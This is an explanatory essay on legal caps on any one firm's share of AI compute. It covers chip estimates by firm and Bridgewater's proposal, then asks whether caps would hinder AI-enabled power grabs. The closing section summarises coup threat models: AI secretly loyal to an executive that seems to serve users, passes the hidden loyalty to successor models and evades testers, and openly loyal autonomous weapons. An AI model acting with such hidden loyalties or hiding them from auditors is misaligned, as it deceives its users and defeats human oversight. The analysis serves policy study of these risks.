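# Per-firm caps on AI capacity as a way to limit concentrated power

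## What is a per-firm cap on AI capacity, and who has proposed one?

A per-firm cap on AI capacity is a legal limit on how much of a country's or the world's AI computing power one company may own, rent or run. No government is known to have such a limit in force. The idea responds to a worry that if two or three companies control the chips that most AI work runs on, those companies, or whoever gains control of them, may acquire power that courts, voters and rivals cannot check. The extreme case is a power grab, in which a person or small group illegitimately seizes control of a state or society. A cap would keep capacity spread across several firms by law rather than leave its distribution to the market.

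### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" is the computing power of AI chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. One H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

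AI companies use compute for training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Training takes a large amount of compute before the model is useful, and inference then takes a little each time someone uses it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text, usually a bit shorter than a word), and inference takes about two.

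Suppose, using invented round figures, that a company has 100,000 H100s that reach a fifth of their rated speed in practice. It trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three and a half days on these chips. The company can then use the same chips to run the model. Generating a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second. If an AI agent working continuously uses 50 tokens a second, each chip can run 20 agents, and the company can run two million at once. With half the chips, it could run one million, or two million at half the pace.

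This is why compute limits how much AI work a firm can do at a time. Copying a trained model costs next to nothing, but a copy with no chip to run on does no work. In general:

agents at work = chips × (tokens per second per chip) ÷ (tokens per second per agent)

A cap on chips limits only the number of chips a firm has. A firm that doubles the tokens it gets from each chip doubles its AI workforce without buying anything. It therefore helps to define effective capacity separately, as compute adjusted for how much useful work a firm's models get from each chip.

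The difference between chips and effective capacity could be large. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports an estimate by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Together, those rates imply that effective capacity grows 12- to 15-fold a year. The newsletter rounds this down to tenfold and projects that OpenAI will go from about 10 million AI workers to a billion in two years. "AI worker" is a loose unit, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable. But if the two growth rates are even roughly right, efficiency accounts for a bit under half of the growth, measured in doublings, and a limit on chips would not restrict that part.

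Any cap also needs an attribution rule to determine which firm's cap a chip counts against. Hyperscalers, the largest data centre owners, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rent out many of their chips, including to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. When a lab runs its model on a chip that Amazon owns, the chip might count against Amazon's cap, the lab's, or both. The rule has to cover affiliates too, which are separate legal entities that a firm owns in part, controls or acts with. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count all of a firm's compute or only its deployment capacity, the part available for inference.

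### Four rules that go by similar names

People who talk of capping or limiting compute may mean any of the rules below. Only a share cap or an absolute cap limits a firm's size.

| Rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share cap | One firm's percentage of a total | With a 20% cap and 10 million H100e in the country, no firm may hold more than 2 million. |
| Absolute cap | The quantity one firm holds, whatever others hold | No firm may hold more than 1 million H100e, whether the country has 5 million or 50 million. |
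| Training-run limit | The compute that goes into one model | No run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but one firm may carry out fifty runs just below that. |
| Supervision threshold | Nothing; crossing it brings closer oversight | A firm with over 5% of national compute must admit inspectors, and may go on growing to 40%. |

Under a share cap, the amount a firm may hold depends on how much its rivals hold. If all other firms together have R chips and the cap is a fraction *s*, the firm may have at most *s*R/(1 − *s*). At 20%, that is one chip for every four held by others. A firm with 2 million H100e would be exactly at this limit if its rivals held 8 million. If a rival scrapped chips and the rivals' total fell to 7 million, the limit would drop to 1.75 million, and the firm would be in breach without having bought any chips. If the rivals instead doubled their stock, the firm's allowance would also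 double. A share cap therefore sets the minimum number of firms that can hold all the capacity, which is five at 20% and twenty at 5%, but doesn't limit total capacity.

An absolute cap does not change with the size of the market, which makes it easier for a firm to plan around. But it becomes more restrictive each year that chips get cheaper and demand grows, so a legislature would have to keep revising it or accept that it limits the industry's growth as well as its concentration. In a small market, it may not limit concentration at all. For example, a firm with 1 million of a country's 1.2 million H100e would comply with the absolute cap in the table.

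Training-run limits address a different concern, that a single model could be too capable for anyone to control. A company could obey such a limit and still own most of the world's chips. Supervision thresholds do depend on the size of the firm, but a firm that accepts the oversight can keep all its chips.

### Greg Jensen's proposal

The best-known recent suggestion to limit one firm's compute came from Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund firm that manages more than $100 billion. He raised the idea in an interview with The Information, a technology news outlet. According to Bridgewater's page *Greg Jensen*, the interview is dated 17 September 2026, and Jensen's view is that the largest holders of AI compute should be regulated like systemically important banks.

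杨 (Yang) gives a more detailed account in a Chinese-language report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* ("Compute has become an indispensable basic resource; Bridgewater says AI compute giants should be regulated"). Jensen said that regulation should cover any company holding more than some percentage of US or global compute, and offered 5% as an example. Such a company could count as systemically important and come under stricter rules. He added that regulators might also limit how much compute a single company can own, so that a few companies do not end up with too high a proportion of it. He supported this idea only mildly, saying in Yang's paraphrase that a ceiling was not unacceptable, and compared it to position limits, the rules in some financial markets on how large a holding one trader may build up. He also wanted regulatory standards to apply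 to any AI model that enters the US ecosystem.

Jensen's 5% figure is a Threshold for supervision, not a cap. The ceiling is a separate idea, and Yang reports no number for it. It is also unclear whether Jensen meant an absolute cap or a share cap. Position limits are usually set as a number of contracts, which suggests an absolute cap, but the aim of stopping a few firms from controlling too high a proportion suggests a share cap.

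His two financial comparisons also imply different rules. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act set up a council of US regulators. According to a speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion, it met a couple of times a year to decide which banks and non-banks were important enough to the financial system to threaten another such crisis. A bank in that class must meet tougher requirements but may stay big, whereas a position limit forbids holdings above a set size. The bank comparison is also loose, because bank supervisors mainly fear that a big bank will fail and drag others down with it, while much of the fear about compute is that a big firm will succeed.

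The word "or" in "US or global" is also a choice, because it makes the rule apply at whichever threshold a firm reaches first. If 60% of the world's AI compute were in the United States, 5% of US compute would be only 3% of the world's. A firm with all its chips in the United States would then reach the US threshold long before the global one, so the global threshold would be redundant for that firm.

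The ceiling is probably less Bridgewater's policy than an idea Jensen was willing to entertain in an interview. Bridgewater published its policy paper, *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, by Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario, on 4 August 2026. Ten days later, Jensen and Bar Dea presented their programme to a wider public in an essay for The New York Times, which the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *This is one of the most important policy decisions of our lifetime* (2026). They asked for a tax on AI tokens, shares in the leading AI companies for every citizen, and strict safety standards for developing, using and releasing models. The essay does not include a limit on a firm's compute.

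By October, coverage no longer mentioned the ceiling. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* describes the 5% threshold as grounds for additional scrutiny and reports Jensen's warning that a small number of AI companies could control a substantial part of the world's computing capacity within a few years. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) also mentions the threshold but not the ceiling. Both articles report that Bridgewater had held informal talks with policymakers of both parties in Washington, and Hedgeweek lists the concentration of economic power among the subjects.

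Bridgewater has a financial interest in AI. Jensen and Bar Dea write in their essay that the firm has invested in AI for years and is among those that "stand to gain from uninterrupted growth in A.I." Its AIA Labs unit exists to generate market returns with AI and machine learning, according to Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence*. Jensen was also an early investor in AI, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney noted in *桥水基金高管：或许要"闹出人命后"人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), a report on his warning that people may not act until AI has begun to kill. On 27 July, weeks before the policy paper, Reuters reported on a note to clients in which Jensen and his two fellow investment chiefs said that regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm but could destabilise the cycle of AI investment by cutting returns or making them harder to predict.

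The two men say their advice runs against their own interest, since Bridgewater would be "disproportionately subject" to the taxes and rules they recommend. That is a fair point about the token tax, which falls on heavy users of AI, but less so about the compute threshold. An asset manager is very unlikely to hold 5% of American compute, so the threshold would instead burden its suppliers and companies whose shares it may own. As a customer, Bridgewater could gain from a ceiling that kept several suppliers in competition, or lose from one that made AI scarce and expensive. Observers quoted by the New York Post, according to HedgeCo.Net, noted that smoother and less contested adoption of AI could benefit the firm's investments. It is hard to tell whether Bridgewater would gain or lose overall. These interests are no reason to dismiss the argument, but the compute proposal doesn't deserve extra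 credit for being a sacrifice.

### Earlier suggestions

Most earlier calls for a compute cap applied to models. Connor Leahy, head of the London AI company Conjecture, called in 2023 for a compute cap to impose a moratorium on frontier training runs. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, later proposed a more detailed scheme in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would cap the total compute behind any AI model's output, including training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and he acknowledges that total compute is a very imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

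Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals about 100,000 H100s at their full rated speed, so a company with a million H100s could run ten separate systems at the limit without breaking any rule. He says his scheme is compatible with efforts to decentralise AI, but it does not itself spread capacity among firms. His case for regulating hardware does apply to share caps, however. Software crosses borders and can be copied at almost no cost, whereas advanced chips are scarce, expensive and countable, and their supply chain is so narrow that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. As algorithms improve, regulators would have to keep lowering his fixed FLOP limits, but they would not have to change a cap of 20% of total capacity for that reason.

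Limits on pace are a more recent variant. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Such a limit, too, could leave one firm with most of the chips.

Before Jensen, the closest proposal to a share cap is one reported second-hand. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) attributes to antitrust scholars the idea of "compute quotas" modelled on spectrum caps, the limits telecoms regulators place on how much radio spectrum one operator may hold. The paper is a broad review that draws on 200 studies and covers topics from privacy in training data to the pay of data annotators. Its mention of compute quotas is some evidence that somebody has had the idea, but much weaker evidence that anyone has worked it out.

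Very little else exists on share caps for AI. Jensen's remarks are the most prominent statement of the idea, but they don't specify the percentage, whose holdings would count towards it, or what a firm over the cap would have to do with its surplus chips. People who think hard about concentration have not settled on a remedy either. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed the industry's drift towards a few giants with Dylan Patel, and wrote afterwards that they had been unable to resolve whether anything could counter the forces behind it, which include economies of scale in training and the scarcity of compute. Limits on one firm's share have long been used in other fields, above all in radio spectrum, but also in power generation and fisheries.

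## Which firms would a cap bind?

Most AI chips belong to cloud and internet companies, while some of the firms with the best models own hardly any. A cap on ownership would therefore bind different firms than a cap on use. At the end of 2025, a 10% cap on ownership would have bound Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A 10% cap on what AI labs use would have bound OpenAI, and Google DeepMind was almost exactly at the limit. Few of these companies disclose how many chips they have, so both lists depend on outside estimates, and some of those estimates are close to the 10% limit.

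### Owners and users at the end of 2025

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It estimates each manufacturer's chip sales mainly from revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' reports and capital spending. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s.

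According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of Google's were TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Microsoft came next with just under 3.5 million, then Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with about 2.3 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. Together the five owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's calculation. The sixth-largest owner was probably CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, with about 850,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

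The list of users is shorter and less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts all the compute they use for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. The last column compares each median with the total in operation, about 16 million H100e. That total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold.

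| Lab | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five together used about 38% of the world's operating compute. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

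The OpenAI figure is one of the firmer ones. Epoch AI estimated it from the 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch assumed that OpenAI's purchases each year followed the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, then divided the capacity by the power each type of chip draws. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

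The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for OpenAI's investors, which put the figure at 1.4 GW. The DeepMind figure depends on more estimates. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were running, and DeepMind may have had 46% of those. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork. The capacity of Meta's lab is just as hard to estimate, because nobody outside the company knows how it splits its chips between frontier models and recommending content.

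### Caps of 5%, 10% and 20%

| Cap | Counted by ownership (of about 20 million sold) | Counted by lab use (of about 16 million running) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, narrowly, Oracle | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 10% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | OpenAI, with Google DeepMind just under |
| 20% | Google | Nobody |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the ownership column because they rent nearly all their computing capacity. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A cap on ownership would barely affect a firm like that, however many chips it ran. Yet a 5% cap on ownership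 could stop Oracle, which has no frontier lab, from buying chips to rent to other firms.

For Google and Meta, the second column counts only their labs, so it would change if lawmakers counted all the AI compute a company uses itself. In Epoch's model, Google had about 3.4 million H100e running. Half did internal work and about a third of the other half ran DeepMind's models for cloud customers, so Google's own use was roughly 2.3 million, or 14% of the world total. Meta's whole fleet, plus what it rented, comes to about 1.8 million, or 11%. A 10% cap on use would then bind Google, Meta and OpenAI. It might also bind Microsoft and Amazon, but Epoch has no estimate of how much those two use themselves.

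A cap could reasonably count all of a company's chips. A chip used to recommend videos today can be used to train a model next month if management chooses, so Google could put more than DeepMind's 1.6 million H100e behind a single project. OpenAI has no such reserve and would have to find someone willing to rent or sell it more chips.

The use column also depends on how quickly new chips are put into use. If the delay were six months rather than three, only about 12 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share would rise to 15%, DeepMind's to 13% and Anthropic's to just under 10%, while SpaceXAI would cross the 5% line. The DeepMind and Meta figures would rise a little less than this, since a longer delay also means fewer of their parents' chips were running. A firm could therefore be over the limit or well under it, depending on which reasonable assumption about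 installation times is used.

Chips are also hard to attribute because cloud companies run labs' models for their own customers. Adding the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, to about 14% of the world total. Epoch leaves those chips out because OpenAI did not pay for them, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay for them. The attribution rule could therefore determine whether OpenAI or Microsoft reaches the cap first.

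### What has changed during 2026

Anthropic has almost certainly moved up the list of users. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). Its reported cloud bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although OpenAI still planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

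Some of Anthropic's growth came from a competitor. In the spring it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself. Based on end-2025 figures, the contract would raise Anthropic's share of the world's operating compute from 7% to 9% and cut SpaceXAI's from 4% to 2%. The list of who owns that compute would not change. By October, Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to the company's prospectus (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

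Anthropic has also begun to acquire its own capacity. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which makes them with Google, and Broadcom spoke of delivering 1 GW in 2026. That would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. If the world's stock tripled to 60 million H100e that year, Anthropic would own a little over 2% of it. Even a 5% cap on ownership would therefore probably not bind Anthropic, though by then it may be using well over 5% of the world's compute.

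### How much room a cap leaves

A share cap of *s* limits a firm's capacity to *sR*/(1 − *s*), where *R* is its rivals' combined capacity. The firm can hold at most a quarter of *R* under a 20% cap, a ninth under a 10% cap and a nineteenth under a 5% cap.

At the end of 2025, the world outside OpenAI was running about 14.3 million H100e. A 20% cap on use would have let OpenAI run up to 3.6 million, twice what it had. A 10% cap would have set the limit at just under 1.6 million, about 160,000 less than OpenAI had. At 5%, it would have had to give up more than half its compute.

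A firm over the cap must shed more chips if it scraps them than if it sells them to rivals, because scrapping also reduces the total. Under a 20% cap on ownership, Google, with 5 million of the 20 million chips, could comply by selling 1 million to rivals. If it scrapped chips instead, it would have to destroy 1.25 million.

Once at its cap, a firm can grow only as fast as all its rivals combined. In a market that triples every year, it can still triple its own capacity every year. But it can no longer outgrow the rest of the market, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done to gain their present shares.

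### Could two labs end up with most of it?

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses those rates for what it calls a naive illustration. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

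The illustration can't continue through the sixth year, when the two labs would need more chips than the world had. They would have to slow down, or the whole industry would have to speed up. Epoch also warns that a year or two of data is too little for a stable trend. Still, at the illustrated pace, a cap that binds nobody today could begin to bind within a few years. OpenAI, starting from 11%, would reach a 20% cap on use in about two years, around the start of 2028. Anthropic, starting from 7%, would reach it in 2029, or earlier if it keeps growing faster than OpenAI. The cap would then limit the two to a combined 40%.

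Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects concentration to come sooner, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding most of the world's compute by 2028. In August 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for the two firms, and that their share was rising (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). They can outbid other buyers because they can earn more from each chip.

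Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies") projects that the industry will add 30 GW this year, 50 GW next year and 70 GW the year after. The two companies would be taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions soon provide more compute than all older capacity.

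These figures do not quite give the two labs a majority. A buyer that starts with no more than half of the stock, and never gets more than half of a year's additions, cannot end up with more than half. Suppose 18 GW was running at the end of 2025, of which the two labs used 3.3 GW, and that they take a third of 2026's additions and 40% of 2027's. To hold most of the world's capacity by the end of 2028, they would need about 72% of that year's additions if all chips were equally efficient. If the 2028 chips did four times as much work per watt as everything older, 56% would be enough. A majority is therefore possible if the labs' share of new compute keeps climbing, but that share has to exceed the half that Patel foresees for 2027.

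By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced far less capacity than they would need to hold most of the world's compute by 2028. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW on top of the 1 to 2 GW it already had, and OpenAI was planning for 30 GW by 2030, according to an analysis by The Information reported in Wallstreetcn (龙, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*). Together that is about 46 GW, or 28% of the 168 GW that Patel's figures imply for the end of 2028. The labs' share of compute would be higher than their share of watts, since much of their capacity will be new. Anthropic has also kept signing contracts, and in an amended filing in November it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*).

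Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, has since cut its forecast for spending on AI chips. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the 13 November revision lowered the forecast by 19% for 2027, 28% for 2028 and 41% for 2029. Lower prices account for much of the cut. The forecast for silicon area, a better guide to how many chips the industry will make, fell by only 17% over 2026 to 2030 and still shows growth of 80% in 2028.

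The biggest buyers' shares would not necessarily shrink with the market. SemiAnalysis gave two reasons for the cuts. The first was that the labs' revenue growth had slowed, so it reduced their expected purchases to what their income could cover, which would lower their share. The second was that lenders had grown wary, above all of projects without a hyperscaler as a committed customer, which would hurt small cloud companies most and push ownership further towards the giants. If the industry added 100 GW by the end of 2028 instead of 150, and OpenAI and Anthropic still got their 46 GW, their share would be 39% rather than 28%. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, also warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb rivals in a crash.

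The labs could also fail to pay for the computing capacity they have contracted. Hutcheson (2026) argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that, based on Anthropic's experience, finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The November cuts are evidence against that view, at least for the industry as a whole. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, largely because of computing costs, and much of its revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment. Its first agreement with SpaceX allows either side to cancel with 90 days' notice.

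The two labs' share of use will probably keep rising, but a majority by 2028 looks like the high end of what is plausible. *AI 2027*, an earlier set of forecasts about the path to very powerful AI, projected a more even distribution. Its *Compute Forecast* gave the largest two or three users a share of 15–20% by December 2027. If that is the share of each, all of them would have been slightly below a 20% cap.

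### Why a count of chips can mislead

All of these shares are shares of rated speed. If each chip a firm runs does *e* times as much useful work as a rival's, and the firm has a fraction *a* of the chips, its share of effective capacity is:

*ae* / (*ae* + 1 − *a*)

For a firm with 10% of the chips and models that do five times as much work per chip, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36% of the world's AI work, even though the firm complies with a 10% cap on chips. With 20% of the chips, it would do 56%. A regulator would have to set the firm's chip limit just below 5% to hold it to a fifth of effective capacity.

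A fivefold advantage is large but conceivable. The AI Corner reported that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a firm would need to be about 18 months ahead of its rivals to have a fivefold advantage. A six-month lead would give an advantage of about 1.7 times, so a firm with 10% of the chips would have 16% of effective capacity. Rivals can narrow such a lead by copying the firm's methods or hiring its staff, but a firm that automates its own research might widen it.

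Useful capacity also appears to have grown faster than rated speed across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This gain affects a share cap only to the extent that some firms get more of it than others, because an equal gain for every firm leaves their shares unchanged.

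H100e is a rough measure even of hardware. It compares chips by their maximum rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. Chips with the same rating can differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can read it. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. The unit would therefore be less accurate for a cap meant to limit how many agents a firm can run.

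A firm's size relative to others can change considerably with the unit of measurement. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much capacity as OpenAI in gigawatts but 68% as much in H100e, because about half of Anthropic's fleet was Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Among cloud companies, Google owns the most AI compute, but Amazon earns the most revenue. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure that quarter, though this spending covers a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

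### A share of what?

Whether a cap binds a firm depends as much on the total used, such as national or world compute, as on the percentage. If 60% (an invented figure) of the 16 million H100e were in the United States and OpenAI ran all its chips there, it would have 18% of American compute but 11% of the world's. A 15% cap would then bind OpenAI if measured against national compute, but not world compute. Actual figures for each country are hard to find. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover where chips are, and American hyperscalers often build abroad.

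The choice between capping world share and capping national share matters even more for China. Since all its companies together own just over 5% of the world's compute, a cap on world share would hardly bind any of them. A firm with half of China's chips would have less than 3% of the world's. A cap on national share would bind it, but regulators would first have to know the national total. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, on top of recorded holdings of about 1 million. China's total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 million, so the firm's apparent share could be twice as large if the regulator used the lowest figure instead of the highest.

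Lawmakers could instead count only the chips that run frontier models, on the grounds that chips used to recommend advertisements do not limit the power of a firm with a powerful AI. The five labs in Epoch's user data had about 6.1 million H100e. Of that total, OpenAI had 28%, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's lab 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. A 20% cap would therefore bind OpenAI and DeepMind and leave Anthropic just below the limit, whereas the same cap measured against all AI chips would have bound no firm.

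This narrower count has serious problems. Epoch has no firm definition of a frontier use, and DeepMind's work in particular overlaps with Google's ordinary products. A firm near the limit would have a strong incentive to label its chips as something else. The data also leave out China's leading labs (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). And with only five firms in the count, all of them could comply with a 20% cap only if each had exactly a fifth. A legislature using this denominator would need to set the cap well above 20%, or count enough smaller developers that the five firms' shares could differ.

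## Would a cap make an AI catastrophe less likely?

A cap on compute would probably make it harder for the leaders of an AI company to seize power. It would do little to stop a head of state, and it might raise the risk that AI systems escape human control. The argument for a cap has four steps:

1. A small group can seize power with AI only if it has far more AI capacity than the people who would resist it.
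2. A firm's AI capacity grows with its compute.
3. A cap leaves most compute in other hands.
4. The firms that hold the rest are independent and would resist.

All four are plausible as generalisations, but some of the likeliest routes to a power grab are exceptions to them.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how somebody might use AI to take over a country. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run the state, and either can refuse. AI that outperforms human experts at weapons design, political strategy and hacking could replace those people, leaving nobody to refuse. The report describes three ways this could help a small group take over: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to somebody,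 and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

The danger of openly loyal AI comes mainly from heads of state. During a military crisis, a president might insist that autonomous weapons obey the commander-in-chief, and override those who want the weapons to refuse illegal orders. With enough such weapons, the president could ignore the courts and clear protesters off the streets without any soldiers' help. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson said that such a president would need neither secrecy nor brilliant AI advice, because the plan is obvious. Even opponents with plenty of compute could not install their own software on robots that the government controls.

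A cap hardly affects this route. The danger depends on whose orders the weapons follow, and the company that makes their software may hold only 1% of the country's compute. At best, a cap would keep more suppliers in business, and some of them might refuse to sell weapons without legal safeguards. But a president who wants obedient weapons needs only one willing supplier, and competition makes it easier to find one.

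Secret loyalty is more of a danger from company executives. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's research to train a model that appears to serve its users but secretly serves him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and eventually the company would sell a descendant to the army or to firms that design military equipment.

The company could do this with very little compute of its own. Suppose it has 3% of national compute and licenses its model to ministries and weapons makers, which run it on their own chips. If those chips make up another 10% of national compute, the company complies with a 5% cap while its model runs on 13%. Buying from several suppliers might not help. Forethought warns that if they all use one developer's AI to design their products, that developer could subvert all of them.

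Davidson sees serious obstacles to such a plot, most of them unrelated to compute. Years later, someone could run a better test on a stored copy of the model and expose the executive. A general-purpose model would also probably not control drones directly, so it would have to design hundreds of specialised systems and hide a way to control them from military reviewers who are already on guard against foreign spies. A cap could add to these obstacles by keeping rival developers at a similar level, since auditors with equally good AI have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

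A cap would most directly limit one group's exclusive access to powerful AI. A group whose AI was far better at hacking than anyone else's might take over the army's robots, and one with a similar lead in weapons design might secretly build its own force. Forethought argues that if everyone had such abilities, different actors could keep one another in check. It expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, AI speeds up AI research and governments merge projects. The leader could then prolong a temporary advantage by buying more chips, which a cap would prevent. Forethought adds in an appendix that sharing a model may not be enough if the compute needed to get the best results from it remains highly concentrated. It still proposes sharing access to the models and does not propose a limit on chips.

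A cap also doesn't restrict who gives the orders inside a firm. A company with 1.6 million H100e, a tenth of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, could run 32 million agents on a 100-billion-parameter model, at 20 agents per chip. If AI had replaced most of the company's staff, one executive could direct all the agents.

Davidson told AXRP that it was much less clear whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government. Its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into those institutions, for instance by asking for political advice or for help hiding a loyalty from testers. A cap therefore mainly hinders the route that is hardest to complete on its own, though it also makes the others somewhat harder.

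A firm can have exclusive access to a model without a large share of compute, by not releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model with strong hacking abilities only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that this gave a small coalition control of abilities that Forethought classes as coup-enabling, however good the coalition's intentions. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, but with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. A cap on compute would not have affected either decision.

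### How much compute would a coup take?

The side with more compute would not necessarily win. In the same interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters succeed by persuading them that everyone else has already joined. They might seize a radio station and announce victory, which soldiers believe because they see no opposition. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest do nothing. Davidson thinks that, similarly, secret loyalties in 10% of military AI systems would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

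This weakens the idea that a group needs far more capacity than everyone who might resist. A rival firm with nine times the compute is no obstacle if it doesn't intervene. It could lend its AI to the courts, the legislature or loyal commanders, or help expose the plot, but its managers might prefer to wait and see who wins.

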